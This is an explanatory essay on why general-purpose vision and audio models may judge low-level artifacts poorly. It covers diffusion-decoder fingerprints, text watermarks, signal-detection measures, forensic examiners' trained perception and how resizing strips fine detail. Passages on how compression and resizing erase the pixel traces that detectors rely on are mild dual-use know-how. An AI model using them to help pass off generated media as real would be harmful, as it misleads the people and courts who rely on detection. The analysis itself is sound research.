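# Why general-purpose models may be poor judges of low-level artifacts they cannot perceive

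## What does it mean for a judge to be unable to perceive an artifact?

General-purpose AI models are large models, trained on broad data, that perform many different tasks from written instructions. People increasingly use them to judge whether a picture is real, whether a voice is synthetic, or whether another AI system did its job. The answer sometimes depends on what the item shows or says, and sometimes on traces in the signal itself (in the pixels, the sound wave or the word frequencies) that can leave the meaning unchanged.

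A photograph that has gone through part of an image generator is a good example. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes how a compressor first shrinks the picture's height and width by a fixed factor, and a decompressor later turns the small version back into a full picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use a factor of 8 and store four numbers at each position in the small grid, so a 512-by-512 colour photograph goes from about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000 and back again. Anyone can run a photograph through just the compressor and decompressor, without the generating step in between.

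The copy that comes out shows the same scene. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) compared such copies with their originals by eye and found no difference in content or meaning, but the copies' frequency profile, roughly the balance between fine detail and broad shapes, resembled that of generated images. This is expected because the decompressor produces the final image in such a generator, so every generated image must carry its fingerprints, as *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) points out. *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) locates the change mainly in fine detail, local texture and edges. Content, layout, size and file format do not change.

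Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain where the detail goes. A photograph consists of a scene plus random noise from the camera's sensor. The compressed version has room for the scene and hardly any for the noise. A decompressor that minimises squared error does best by returning the average of all the photographs that fit the compressed version, and averaging cancels noise. If x is the photograph and z its compressed version, the variance of x splits into two parts:

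Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)]

The copy keeps the variance that z explains, Var(E[x|z]), and loses the rest, E[Var(x|z)], which contains the noise, mostly at high frequencies. Real compressors are trained on mixed objectives, so this derivation describes them only approximately, but measurements show that they also lose fine detail.

A suitable detector picks up the difference easily. One that Nebioglu and colleagues tested, which reads frequency patterns, flagged 1% of real photographs as fake, but 91% after the round trip, although nobody had edited or generated anything in those copies. Other detectors flagged between 61% and 94% of the copies. In pictures that an AI tool had partly repainted, the round trip alone accounted for 97% of the change in the frequency profile outside the repainted patch.

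Whether those flags are errors depends on the question. Nearly all of them correctly identify files that passed through a generator's decompressor, but they are false alarms if someone wants to know whether the scene was ever in front of a camera. The trace is evidence of a file's history, and only indirectly of whether the picture shows a real scene.

Whether anyone can perceive a trace depends on the observer and the material. Nebioglu and colleagues also tested 153 people on partly repainted pictures, some with the trace everywhere and some with the original pixels restored outside the repainted patch. When the patch lay away from the most eye-catching content, restoring the pixels lowered people's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on pictures of faces, but by only 0.6 points on indoor scenes, which is indistinguishable from zero. People apparently notice slight damage to a face but miss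 it in an indoor scene.

### Signal and meaning

A trace of this sort is a low-level artifact, a feature of the signal that need not change what the content means. A semantic inconsistency is an error in what the content shows or says, such as a hand with six fingers or a shadow that falls toward the lamp. A person can describe such an error in words, and it usually remains visible in a poor copy. *AlignGemini* (2025) treats detecting each as a separate task with its own blind spot. A content checker has nothing to find in a generated picture of a plausible kitchen, while heavy compression and resizing can remove the pixel trace even from a picture that is plainly absurd.

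The same distinction applies to audio. The program that turns predicted sound features into audio may leave faint irregularities in a cloned voice's waveform, even when the sentence the voice reads is correct. A transcript would reveal an impossible date such as 31 June, but not these irregularities.

Text can carry artifacts in its word statistics. One type of watermark uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half, with a new split for each word, and makes the generator more likely to choose words from one half. In 200 words of ordinary prose, about 100 fall in the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 130 such words is more than four standard deviations above that average, yet it can read perfectly well.

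The instrument that caught the copied photographs is a specialised detector, a model or statistical test built or trained for one detection task. A judge here is a model asked to grade, compare or classify an item. A monitor is a judge or detector that checks a stream of items in use and raises alarms. General models in these roles are often vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, or audio language models, which do the same with sound.

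General-purpose models appeal as judges largely because they are convenient. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from nine providers on the same 198 portraits through a single programming interface. Each model received the same instruction and the same four labelled examples, so switching judges meant changing little more than a name in the request. A specialised detector, by contrast, needs a training set and tends to lose accuracy on generators that the set did not include. Kim and colleagues describe the hope that general visual reasoning will carry over to forensic work without task-specific training. Many tests are zero-shot, meaning that they omit the examples too and the model works from the instruction alone.

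A conventional detector returns a score, while a general model can explain its verdict in words, for example by pointing to blurred hair or an impossible background. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) gives this ability as one reason researchers have turned to such models. An editor or a court can dispute the explanation, whether or not it describes what actually produced the verdict.

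### Three ways to miss a trace

A wrong answer about a low-level artifact can arise at three points, and from the outside the results may look identical.

The signal may be lost before it reaches the judge, and then no instruction can recover it. Websites recompress uploads, and some models shrink a picture before it reaches their encoder, the part that turns an image or a sound into lists of numbers for the language part. *AlignGemini* deliberately did this kind of damage, shrinking pictures, compressing them, adding noise and enlarging them again, to remove pixel traces while keeping errors of content. This kind of degradation cut the detection rate of pixel-based detectors by 16% or more.

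A signal may also reach the model without affecting its answer. In this case, the numbers inside the model differ between the photograph and its copy, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on those numbers) can separate the two, but the model gives the same answer for both. Text offers a suggestive example because a language model receives it without the losses of an image encoder. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) studies how to recognise evaluation scores produced by a language model from patterns across many scores. On some of the data, prompted language models reached an F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, of 51.5%, or 58.7% when given comparisons and charts. A detector that modelled the patterns explicitly did far better. These results show that having the material in the prompt was not enough for accurate detection, although they cannot prove that the prompted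 models registered the patterns internally.

Finally, a trace may affect the judge's answer but be misread, because the judge does not correctly link it to the class it indicates. Salamon and colleagues showed models a real portrait beside a generated one and asked which was the fake. On pairs with images from Google's Gemini 3, the older Gemini 2.5 was right 21.3% of the time, and reversing every answer would raise that to 78.7%. A judge that could not tell the two pictures apart would be right about 50% of the time over many pairs, so something consistently moved Gemini 2.5's answers in the wrong direction.

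The experiment does not establish what that something was. It could have been a pixel trace, or the polish of a new generator's portraits beside photographs from Flickr. Salamon and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra photograph interfered with the model's classification, though Gemini 2.5 had reached only 40.3% on Gemini 3 images shown singly. GPT-4o also did poorly on the pairs, scoring 26.0%, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%.

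These failures need very different fixes. A better copy of the file helps only where the signal was lost. A few labelled examples might correct a model that interprets the signal backwards, but they would not help a model whose encoder never received it.

### Measuring a judge

Raw accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge can perceive an artifact. Salamon and colleagues' dataset has 350 generated portraits and 50 photographs, so a judge that answered "fake" every time would score 87.5% without looking at the pictures. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each class. The same judge would get 100% on the fakes and 0% on the photographs, which averages to 50%, or chance. Salamon and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting results for each generator separately against a 50% baseline.

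Judges that grade other models' work can mislead in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that a judge that marks every response correct produces a score of 100%, however many are actually correct. Less extreme errors also distort the score. If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, a system that is right 10% of the time scores 0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 36%.

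Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint stimuli, separates a judge's ability to tell two classes apart from its tendency to favor one answer. With "fake" as the target class, the hit rate is the share of fakes that the judge calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that it calls fake. In *Jack of all trades, master of one*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024) apply the same scheme to forensic examiners who compare fingerprints, faces and cartridge cases, with "same source" as the target.

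The sensitivity index combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. We can imagine that the judge gives each item a suspicion score, and that the scores of real and fake items form two bell curves of equal width. d′ is the distance between their peaks. A judge with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.0. With 60% hits and 50% false alarms, d′ is about 0.25, and the curves overlap almost completely.

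Two other measures need graded scores rather than a bare "real" or "fake." AUROC is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random real item; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In work by Nebioglu and colleagues, a simple classifier that read only the frequency profile of the unrepainted areas separated real from repainted pictures with an AUROC of 0.941, which fell to exactly 0.500 once the original pixels were restored. The equal error rate, common in work on synthetic speech, is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. Lower is better, and 50% is chance.

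The table shows the measures for the two invented judges and two real ones. The last two columns follow from d′, assuming equal bell curves.

| Judge | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, strong | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 84% | 0.92 | 16% |
| Invented, weak | 60% | 50% | 0.25 | 55% | 0.57 | 45% |
| People, repainted pictures (Nebioglu and colleagues) | 63.8% | 28.4% | 0.92 | 67.7% | 0.74 | 32% |
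| Claude Opus 4.8, portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.3 | 64.0% | 0.82 | 26% |

The last two rows are based on different pictures, so they can't be used to rank people against the model, but they do show how d′ and balanced accuracy can disagree. Claude Opus 4.8 has the higher d′ but the lower balanced accuracy because it called more than two thirds of the real photographs AI-generated. Kim and colleagues measure this bias with the criterion c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)], where zero is neutral and a negative value means a tendency to answer "AI". They report a c of −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, its balanced accuracy would be about 74%.

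Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 generated portraits in the same test. Because z(100%) is infinite, Kim and colleagues added 0.5 to each count before computing the model's d′ of 3.41. The model also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated, which held its balanced accuracy to 88.6%. None of these measures reflects how rare fakes are in actual use, which matters a great deal for a monitor.

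A language model's ability to tell two cases apart cannot always be separated cleanly from its leaning toward one answer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on 168,000 trials of factual discrimination while varying temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Temperature changed both sensitivity and the criterion, whereas rewards that make a human observer more or less cautious would shift only the criterion. A d′ or an AUROC therefore describes a model at particular settings.

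## What do forensic examiners show about the limits of trained perception?

Human judges are a useful comparison for AI judges because researchers can test novices and people with decades of practice on the same items. Forensic examiners, who compare fingerprints, faces, cartridge cases or voices for the courts, are the obvious people to study. Their skill might come from generally sharp perception, which we might expect a capable general-purpose judge to share, or from practice on one kind of signal, without which even a judge that is good at everything else could lack the skill. The evidence partly supports both explanations, but the largest gains come with practice.

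### What untrained viewers miss

In 2010 Hany Farid and Mary Bravo showed people computer-generated scenes of simple geometric objects, some with physically impossible shadows or reflections. Viewers identified the tampered scenes almost every time when the shadows ran in opposite directions, but their accuracy fell close to chance when a scene mixed shadows from two lamps on the same side of the room.

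An impossible shadow is a semantic inconsistency that is easy to find with a ruler. Light travels in straight lines, so a lamp, the tip of a post and the tip of the post's shadow all lie on one line in space. Linear perspective keeps straight lines straight, so the three points also line up in the picture. An analyst draws a line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it. In a genuine picture with one light source, all such lines cross at the position of the light, which may be well outside the frame.

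To write this as an equation, give each picture point the coordinates (u, v, 1). If **l** is the light, **x** a point on an object and **s** the matching point on its shadow, the three line up exactly when

det[**l** **x** **s**] = 0

Two pairs of object and shadow points are enough to locate the light, and any further pair can be used to check whether the shadows are consistent. Suppose pixels are counted from the top left corner of a picture. One post has its tip at (200, 100) and its shadow's tip at (300, 150), and another has its tip at (100, 300) and its shadow's tip at (150, 450). The lines through both pairs pass through the corner, so the light must be there. If a third post has its tip at (250, 200) and its shadow's tip at (300, 220), the line through them meets the left edge 100 pixels below the corner, so no single light could have cast all three shadows.

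Flat mirrors allow the same kind of check. The lines joining points on an object to their reflections are all perpendicular to the mirror, so they are parallel in space, and perspective makes them converge on a single vanishing point in the image.

Researchers later used seven online experiments to test whether people use this information when a scene contains it. The scenes were realistic city streets with one light source and enough objects to carry out the construction. Viewers knew there was only one light, saw which lamppost to judge, and could take as long as they liked. Even so, the 102 people in the first experiment were right only 61% of the time, with a d′ of 0.41. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows and caught 46% of the false ones. When other participants rotated the shadow into place themselves, about half of their settings were more than 10 degrees off.

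Viewers' accuracy in judging reflections depended heavily on the size of the error. Each picture showed a street sign beside a reflective building front, and in half of them the researchers had replaced the sign's reflection with that of a sign several metres away. When the direction of the vanishing point was off by about 1 degree, viewers scored 50%, which is chance. In a different set of scenes, viewers scored 73% with an error of 3.5 degrees and 62% with an error of 2.4 degrees. People seem to have judged whether a reflection looked about right rather than working out where it had to be. Nobody had taught them how to work this out, so the experiments measure what people do unprompted, and each person saw only four test scenes.

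One possible reason is that the visual system discounts lighting early on, which helps people recognise a chair in any light but gives them little chance to learn what correct shadows look like. This is a hypothesis about vision in general, and these experiments did not test it directly.

A good image generator may leave no wrong shadow to find, and people have become less accurate at spotting generated pictures as the generators have improved. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified pictures from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found an average accuracy of 54%, among 165 users judging Midjourney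 pictures. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers to an online quiz from more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. The quiz used different pictures, which may fully explain the gap between 62% and 54%.

Exceptional skill at recognising faces helps only slightly in spotting generated ones. Researchers at two Australian universities tested 36 "super-recognisers", who have this skill, and 89 ordinary participants. According to the technology site TechSpot, the ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance at telling generated faces from real ones, and the super-recognisers beat them by a small margin. Both groups overestimated their ability to the same degree. The small margin makes some sense, because super-recognisers are good at telling whether two pictures show the same person,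 and a generated portrait can be a convincing picture of someone who does not exist.

### What years of practice add

Growns and colleagues compared 85 working examiners (42 in fingerprints, 30 in firearms and 13 in faces) with 93 novices from an online panel. Everyone did four tasks, each of which involved judging 40 pairs as "same" or "different". Three tasks used materials from the examiners' specialties: faces, fingerprints, and the cartridge cases that firearms examiners match to guns. The fourth used marks from invented stamping tools, which no participant had studied. The table gives each group's average d′.

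| Task | Novices | Face examiners | Fingerprint examiners | Firearms examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.65 | 2.19 | 1.95 | 1.86 |
| Fingerprints | 0.38 | 2.20 | 2.91 | 1.34 |
| Cartridge cases | 2.31 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.39 |
| Invented marks | 1.41 | 2.47 | 2.29 | 2.20 |

Each kind of examiner did best in their own field. The difference is large on fingerprints. For an unbiased judge, a d′ of 0.38 means about 58% correct, and 2.91 means about 93%. On faces, the same conversion gives about 80% for novices and 86% for face examiners. Everyone gets a lot of everyday practice with faces, which may leave less for professional training to add. But novices also did well on cartridge cases, which they had presumably never compared, so some of the difference between tasks must come from how hard the chosen pairs were. Comparing groups within a row is therefore safer than comparing rows.

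Examiners were also better than novices outside their own field. Face and firearms examiners together averaged 1.60 on fingerprints, against the novices' 0.38. On the invented marks, examiners of all kinds averaged 2.29, against the novices' 1.41. Greater effort probably doesn't explain the difference, because examiners reported slightly less motivation than novices. Examiners were no better than novices at learning how often shapes appeared in a series of patterns, so they seem to have some general skill at comparing images, but not an advantage at every visual task.

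It isn't clear where this general skill comes from. People who are good at comparing images may choose forensic work, or examiners may learn strategies that also work on other materials. The study could not separate these explanations because it tested people who were already examiners. Oddly, how well examiners did in their own field did not predict how well they did outside it (the correlation was −0.09). Growns and colleagues suggest that training narrows the differences between experts within their field, which would hide any link.

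Growns and colleagues planned to recruit 50 examiners per discipline but fell short, so they pooled examiners into those working inside and outside their field, in an analysis they call exploratory. These limitations matter most for cartridge cases, where firearms examiners scored 3.39 and the other examiners 3.16, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. The advantage of fingerprint examiners on fingerprints is far too large to depend on how the examiners were grouped.

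Fingerprint examiners also show what this kind of skill consists of. Robson, Tangen and Searston (2021), in *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*, matched 44 accredited examiners with 44 novices of the same age, gender and education. In one task, participants saw a small fragment of a fingerprint and had to find it in the whole print. Examiners and novices in an earlier study had marked which parts of a print were most and least useful for identifying it. Some fragments showed details marked as most useful, such as the point where two parallel ridges diverge, and others showed plain ridges or smudges marked as least useful. Half of the prints were intact, and in the other half software had scrambled everything except the fragment.

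Robson and colleagues combined speed and accuracy into one score, where 0 is the average of all results and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Examiners scored 1.04 on the useful fragments and novices scored 0.16. On the less useful fragments, examiners scored −0.68 and novices −0.52, which was not a reliable difference. When the less useful fragment was in a scrambled print, novices did better than examiners. Years of looking for the details that identify a finger apparently do not make someone better at finding other details in the same image, and may sometimes make them worse.

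Results from a second task complicate that account. Participants looked for a single difference between two otherwise identical prints. Examiners were better than novices at finding changes to both useful and less useful details in intact prints, but not in scrambled ones. Robson and colleagues had predicted that examiners would do better only on useful details in intact prints, but neither experiment showed that pattern. They also replaced their planned measures of performance after seeing that nearly everyone found the fragments eventually. Still, in both experiments, examiners had a larger advantage when the image had the structure of a real fingerprint.

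The examiners had 5 to 40 years of experience, but more experience did not predict better performance in either task. Growns and colleagues cite similar findings for face examiners, whose AUROC on a test that resembled real casework ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. Job title and years of experience are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a particular examiner is.

An older study found that much less of examiners' skill carried over to other kinds of images. Searston and Tangen (2017), in *Expertise with unfamiliar objects is flexible to changes in task*, tested fingerprint examiners and novices on fingerprints and on upside-down photographs of faces. Upside-down faces are a good control because they vary naturally, as fingerprints do, but hardly anyone has practice with them. In the first experiment, participants searched 40 images for the one that belonged to a different category, such as a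 loop-shaped print among whorls or a woman's face among men's. Examiners found 92% of the odd prints and novices 32%. Examiners found 74% of the odd faces and novices 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the examiners took almost twice as long.

In the second experiment, a new group of examiners saw each pair of images for only 400 milliseconds and then judged whether the images matched. They did better than novices on fingerprints, though by much less than in the search task, and about as well as novices on faces. Searston and Tangen conclude that the examiners rely on memory of the many prints they have seen, and that this memory helps little with other materials.

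Small samples probably explain part of the apparent conflict with the finding that examiners beat novices at everything they compared. Each experiment by Searston and Tangen had only 16 examiners and 16 novices. In the larger study by Growns and colleagues, examiners from other fields beat novices on upright faces by 0.42 standard deviations. With groups of 16, an effect that small would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. The examiners' 13-point lead in the face search could therefore have been a real advantage that the experiment was too small to confirm, although their slower answers may also have contributed. Sample size is a weaker explanation for the near tie at 400 milliseconds, but general comparison skill may need more time than that for deliberate checking, whereas familiarity with fingerprints works at a glance.

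In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali (2026) tested 32 intelligence analysts before and after a short, structured course on telling real images from generated ones. Their accuracy started at 72% and rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points. If half of the pictures were real, accuracy on the generated ones rose by only about 4 points. The course seems mainly to have made analysts less likely to reject real photographs, which is valuable in their work but is different from learning to see a new trace.

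### When an instrument does the comparing

Courts have had to decide how much to trust human perception when a better instrument may exist. In common-law countries, they admit expert testimony only if it could help a judge or jury make a decision they could not make unaided. Courts have often assumed that judges and juries can compare voices just by listening. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), the court refused to hear an expert on voice comparison because the jury was "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices itself. In the English case *R v Flynn* (2008), specialists had said the recordings were too poor for them to analyse, yet the Court of Appeal thought the jury could still compare the voices.

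Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, describe these cases and set out how to test the assumption. Their instrument is a forensic voice-comparison system. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers that characterises the voice, and statistical models trained on recordings from known speakers then compare the two lists. The system does not answer "same" or "different". Its output is a likelihood ratio:

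LR = p(evidence | same speaker) / p(evidence | different speakers)

A likelihood ratio of 100 means that the sounds on the two recordings are 100 times more probable if one man produced both than if two different men from the relevant population did. It does not mean there is a 99% chance that one man produced both, because that probability also depends on the odds before hearing the recordings. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. In Basu and colleagues' test, the largest ratios for recordings of the same man were about 750. If the other evidence puts the odds that the defendant made a call at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 750 would raise them to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%. The system provides only the ratio, and the court combines it with the other evidence.

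To measure how good the ratios are, forensic scientists use a cost called Cllr. If the s values are the ratios for Ns pairs from the same speaker, and the d values are the ratios for Nd pairs from different speakers, then

Cllr = ½ [ (1/Ns) Σ log₂(1 + 1/s) + (1/Nd) Σ log₂(1 + d) ]

A system that always reports a ratio of 1 gives the court no information and has a Cllr of exactly 1, and lower values are better. For a pair from the same speaker, a ratio of 100 adds about 0.014 to the first sum, while a ratio of 1/100 adds about 6.7. Confident mistakes therefore raise Cllr sharply, and a system that exaggerates can score worse than one that always reports 1. The equal error rate misses this problem because it ignores the threshold a judge uses, so a biased judge can score well on it and still mislead a court that accepts its ratios as stated.

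People can use the same scale. Basu and colleagues asked listeners to complete a sentence stating how many times more likely the voices' properties were under one explanation than under the other. A tentative judgment therefore counts differently from a confident one, as in a courtroom.

Validation means testing the system on pairs with known answers, under conditions like those of the case. Basu and colleagues used recordings that reproduced the conditions of a real case. One recording in each pair imitated a landline call with background voices and lossy compression, and the other imitated an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. The speakers were Australian men, each recorded on several occasions about a week or more apart. When the system gave a ratio for one man's voice, the researchers left all his recordings out of the calibration data, so that prior exposure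 to his voice could not improve the system's performance.

In an earlier validation on the full recordings, which were 46 and 126 seconds long, the system's Cllr was 0.21. On 61 pairs of excerpts of about 15 seconds, it was 0.42, a worse result. A validation figure therefore applies to a system under particular conditions, and quoting the 0.21 in a case with short recordings would overstate the evidence.

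Listeners generally do worse than such systems. Basu and colleagues describe the one earlier comparison that used this generation of technology. In it, the best method of combining many British listeners' answers gave a Cllr of 0.69 (lower is better), compared with 0.26 for the system. Individual listeners' equal error rates ranged from 13% to 67%, and the system's was 4%. Listeners who said they knew the accent well were no more accurate than the others. In a different study, ten listeners could see an automatic system's score before they answered, and only one made fewer errors than the system alone.

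Individual listeners also differ in how readily they report a match. On one deliberately difficult set of recordings, some missed 13% of the matches and others missed 90%, while false alarms ranged from 10% to 97%. Pooling many listeners' answers can average out some of these differences, but it cannot add information that none of them heard. On the same difficult material, another group's pooled and calibrated answers had a Cllr of 1, which means they were no more informative than giving no answer.

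Most of these people had no training. Specialists who combine careful listening with acoustic measurement equalled an automatic system in one study and beat one in another. Untrained listeners also outperformed older systems on recordings shorter than about 10 seconds, so automatic systems do not always outperform people. The specialists' results fit the pattern from fingerprints, where people do much better on material they have trained on.

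### Trusting a method that nobody can follow

Nobody can read the neural network's list of numbers and say why two voices match. Some philosophers, called computational reliabilists, argue that a person can still be justified in believing a computer's result if the process behind it gives correct results reliably enough. Tests with known answers provide the justification in place of an explanation. People already rely on instruments such as thermometers this way, though few could explain how they work.

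The main difficulty is deciding which tests are relevant. Good results on landline calls are weak evidence of how an instrument will perform on a voice message recorded in a moving car. Someone has to judge whether the differences matter, which requires some understanding of what the instrument responds to. If the instrument is opaque, a single error is also hard to catch, because a wrong ratio looks just like a right one. The problem is worse in an adversarial setting, where a forger can look for conditions that the validation left out.

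But human examiners are opaque too. Fingerprint examiners can point to the ridges they compared, but the advantage they show after 400 milliseconds can hardly come from deliberate reasoning they could report. A court that distrusts an instrument because nobody can follow its workings should also ask for the examiner's tested error rate. A plausible explanation doesn't show how often an examiner is wrong, and the same caution applies to the reasons AI models give for their verdicts.

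### How far the comparison extends to AI judges

The human evidence gives some reason to doubt that general ability is enough to detect low-level artifacts. Super-recognisers are exceptionally good at recognising faces, but this skill helps them little in detecting generated ones. Forensic examiners' advantages are largest on the materials and features their work has taught them to use. If a general-purpose model learned mostly to connect pictures with descriptions of what they show, sensor noise would have been of little use to it during training.

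People's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and there is no reason to assume that models' confidence is a better one. In some of the reflection experiments, more confident answers were slightly more likely to be right. But in the super-recogniser study, more skilled people overestimated themselves just as much as less skilled people.

The comparison between examiners and models is also limited. In the experiments by Growns and colleagues, examiners and novices looked at the same pictures, so differences in their scores reflect differences in the people. A model may receive a poorer copy of the file than the user has, so its score can reflect lost signal as well as lack of skill.

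A model's training is also quite different from an examiner's. An examiner in Australia trains for five years in one discipline, passes a test that lasts several days and applies for recertification every five years. A general model has processed far more images than any examiner could, on almost every subject, but it may never have been corrected about the trace in question. Human limits do not set a ceiling for a model, which might pick up some signals that people cannot. In Kim and colleagues' test of portraits, the best models did better than young adults.

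People are also much harder to test. In a pilot for the voice study, 122 pairs took too long and exhausted the listeners, so Basu and colleagues halved the number. The full validation set for the automatic system contains 9,831 pairs. An AI judge can also work through a set of that size, so its reliability under given conditions is much easier to measure. But two examiners will often make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch some of them. Copies of the same model with the same settings will tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting more copies adds little.

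## Where is the signal lost between the file and the model's answer?

Before a vision-language model answers a question about a picture, software shrinks the picture if it is too large and cuts it into small square patches. The encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, and a small network called the connector converts these into the form the language model takes as input. The language model then processes them with the question, layer by layer, and writes an answer. Cutting the picture into patches only rearranges the pixels, but every other step can weaken or remove a low-level trace. Even a trace that survives every step may not affect the answer.

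### Resizing

Shrinking an image replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with fewer pixels. On the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, a row of four grey levels, 102, 98, 102, 98, becomes 100, 100 when averaged in pairs. A smooth row of 100, 100, 100, 100 gives the same result, so nobody can tell from the small version which row it came from. A slower pattern, 102, 102, 98, 98, becomes 102, 98 and keeps its contrast. Halving a picture therefore removes the finest detail first, which is where a generator's decompressor leaves much of its trace.

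Real resizing programs use various formulas, and some weaken fine patterns without cancelling them. A crude program that keeps every second pixel would turn the alternating row into 102, 102, which looks like a smooth, slightly brighter patch.

How much an image shrinks depends on the model and its settings. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models from version 4.7 on take images of up to 2,576 pixels on the longer side and up to 4,784 patches of 28 by 28 pixels. For other Claude models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches. The patch limit usually matters more. In an example from Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, which gives the exact rule, a scanned page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels shrinks to 924 by 1,307 under the lower limits because it has too many patches, even though neither side is too long.

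OpenAI keeps pictures at full size by default for GPT-6 Astra, unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. It rejects any picture that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Developers can choose cheaper settings, including one called "high" that reduces a 2,048 by 2,048 pixel picture to 1,600 by 1,600. The table applies the published rules to a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel phone photograph.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Share of pixels left |
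|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | 100% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 31% |
| Other Claude models | 1,269 × 952 | 10% |
| GPT-4o, "high" | 1,024 × 768 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 384 | 2% |

Google's *Media resolution* instead gives limits in tokens (units of the language model's input). The default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 is about 1,120 tokens per picture, with settings from 280 to 2,240. These numbers alone don't show how many pixels the encoder works from.

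Many generated pictures are small enough to avoid resizing. Every Claude model, and GPT-6 Astra on its default setting, receives a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at full size. If one of these models fails on such a picture, its own resizing is not the reason, although a website may have shrunk or recompressed the file earlier. Anthropic also lets developers request an error message instead of automatic resizing, which helps when testing a judge on fine detail. Whatever the picture's size, neither Claude nor OpenAI's models receive the file's metadata, where a camera or generator may have recorded its name.

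### Why later steps cannot restore what is gone

The averaged row of grey levels illustrates a general theorem called the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written I(X;Y), which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, so that Z depends on X only through Y. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be added up in two ways:

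I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero here because Z depends on X only through Y. The term I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y).

Let X be the answer to "was the row alternating or smooth?", with both equally likely. The original row determines X, so it carries 1 bit about X, while the averaged row carries 0 bits. The encoder and the language model can't recover the lost bit, so the final answer also carries 0 bits, even with a better prompt or longer reasoning.

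The inequality holds only when the shrunken picture is the model's sole source. A model that can open the original file with a separate program has another way to detect the trace. A model may also reach the right verdict from a semantic inconsistency that survives resizing.

*When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the encoder. All visual information enters the model through it, so the quality of its output limits everything that follows. But the inequality sets only an upper limit. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular encoder discards a particular trace, and whether the language model comes close to that limit.

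### The encoder and the connector

Encoders can have enough room for fine detail. LLaVA-1.5, an often-studied open model, splits a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches. Each patch enters the encoder as 588 numbers (14 by 14 pixels in three colours) and leaves as 1,024. If detail is lost in between, the likely cause is training, because LLaVA's encoder, CLIP, learned by matching pictures to captions.

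Some encoders respond oddly to simple changes in the signal. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) altered the contrast of 50 pictures by increasing amounts and compared the encoders' output before and after. The output for a level-10 change was slightly closer to the original than the output for a level-5 change. In one encoder, even level 20 differed little from level 5, although people noticed the change from about level 6. This suggests a blind area, but similarity is a single number that summarizes thousands of values. A small, consistent shift in a few of those values could leave the similarity almost unchanged and still be enough for a classifier to detect the change.

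A probe tests for that kind of shift directly. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the output of a frozen encoder called PE. An ordinary linear probe averaged 84.8% on nine collections of real and generated pictures from the internet. Starting the probe's training from the encoder's representations of the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" raised the average to 92.9%. The encoder's output was the same both times, so a probe's accuracy can understate how much information the output contains. But the real and generated pictures may have differed in content as well as in pixel traces, so the result doesn't isolate low-level artifacts.

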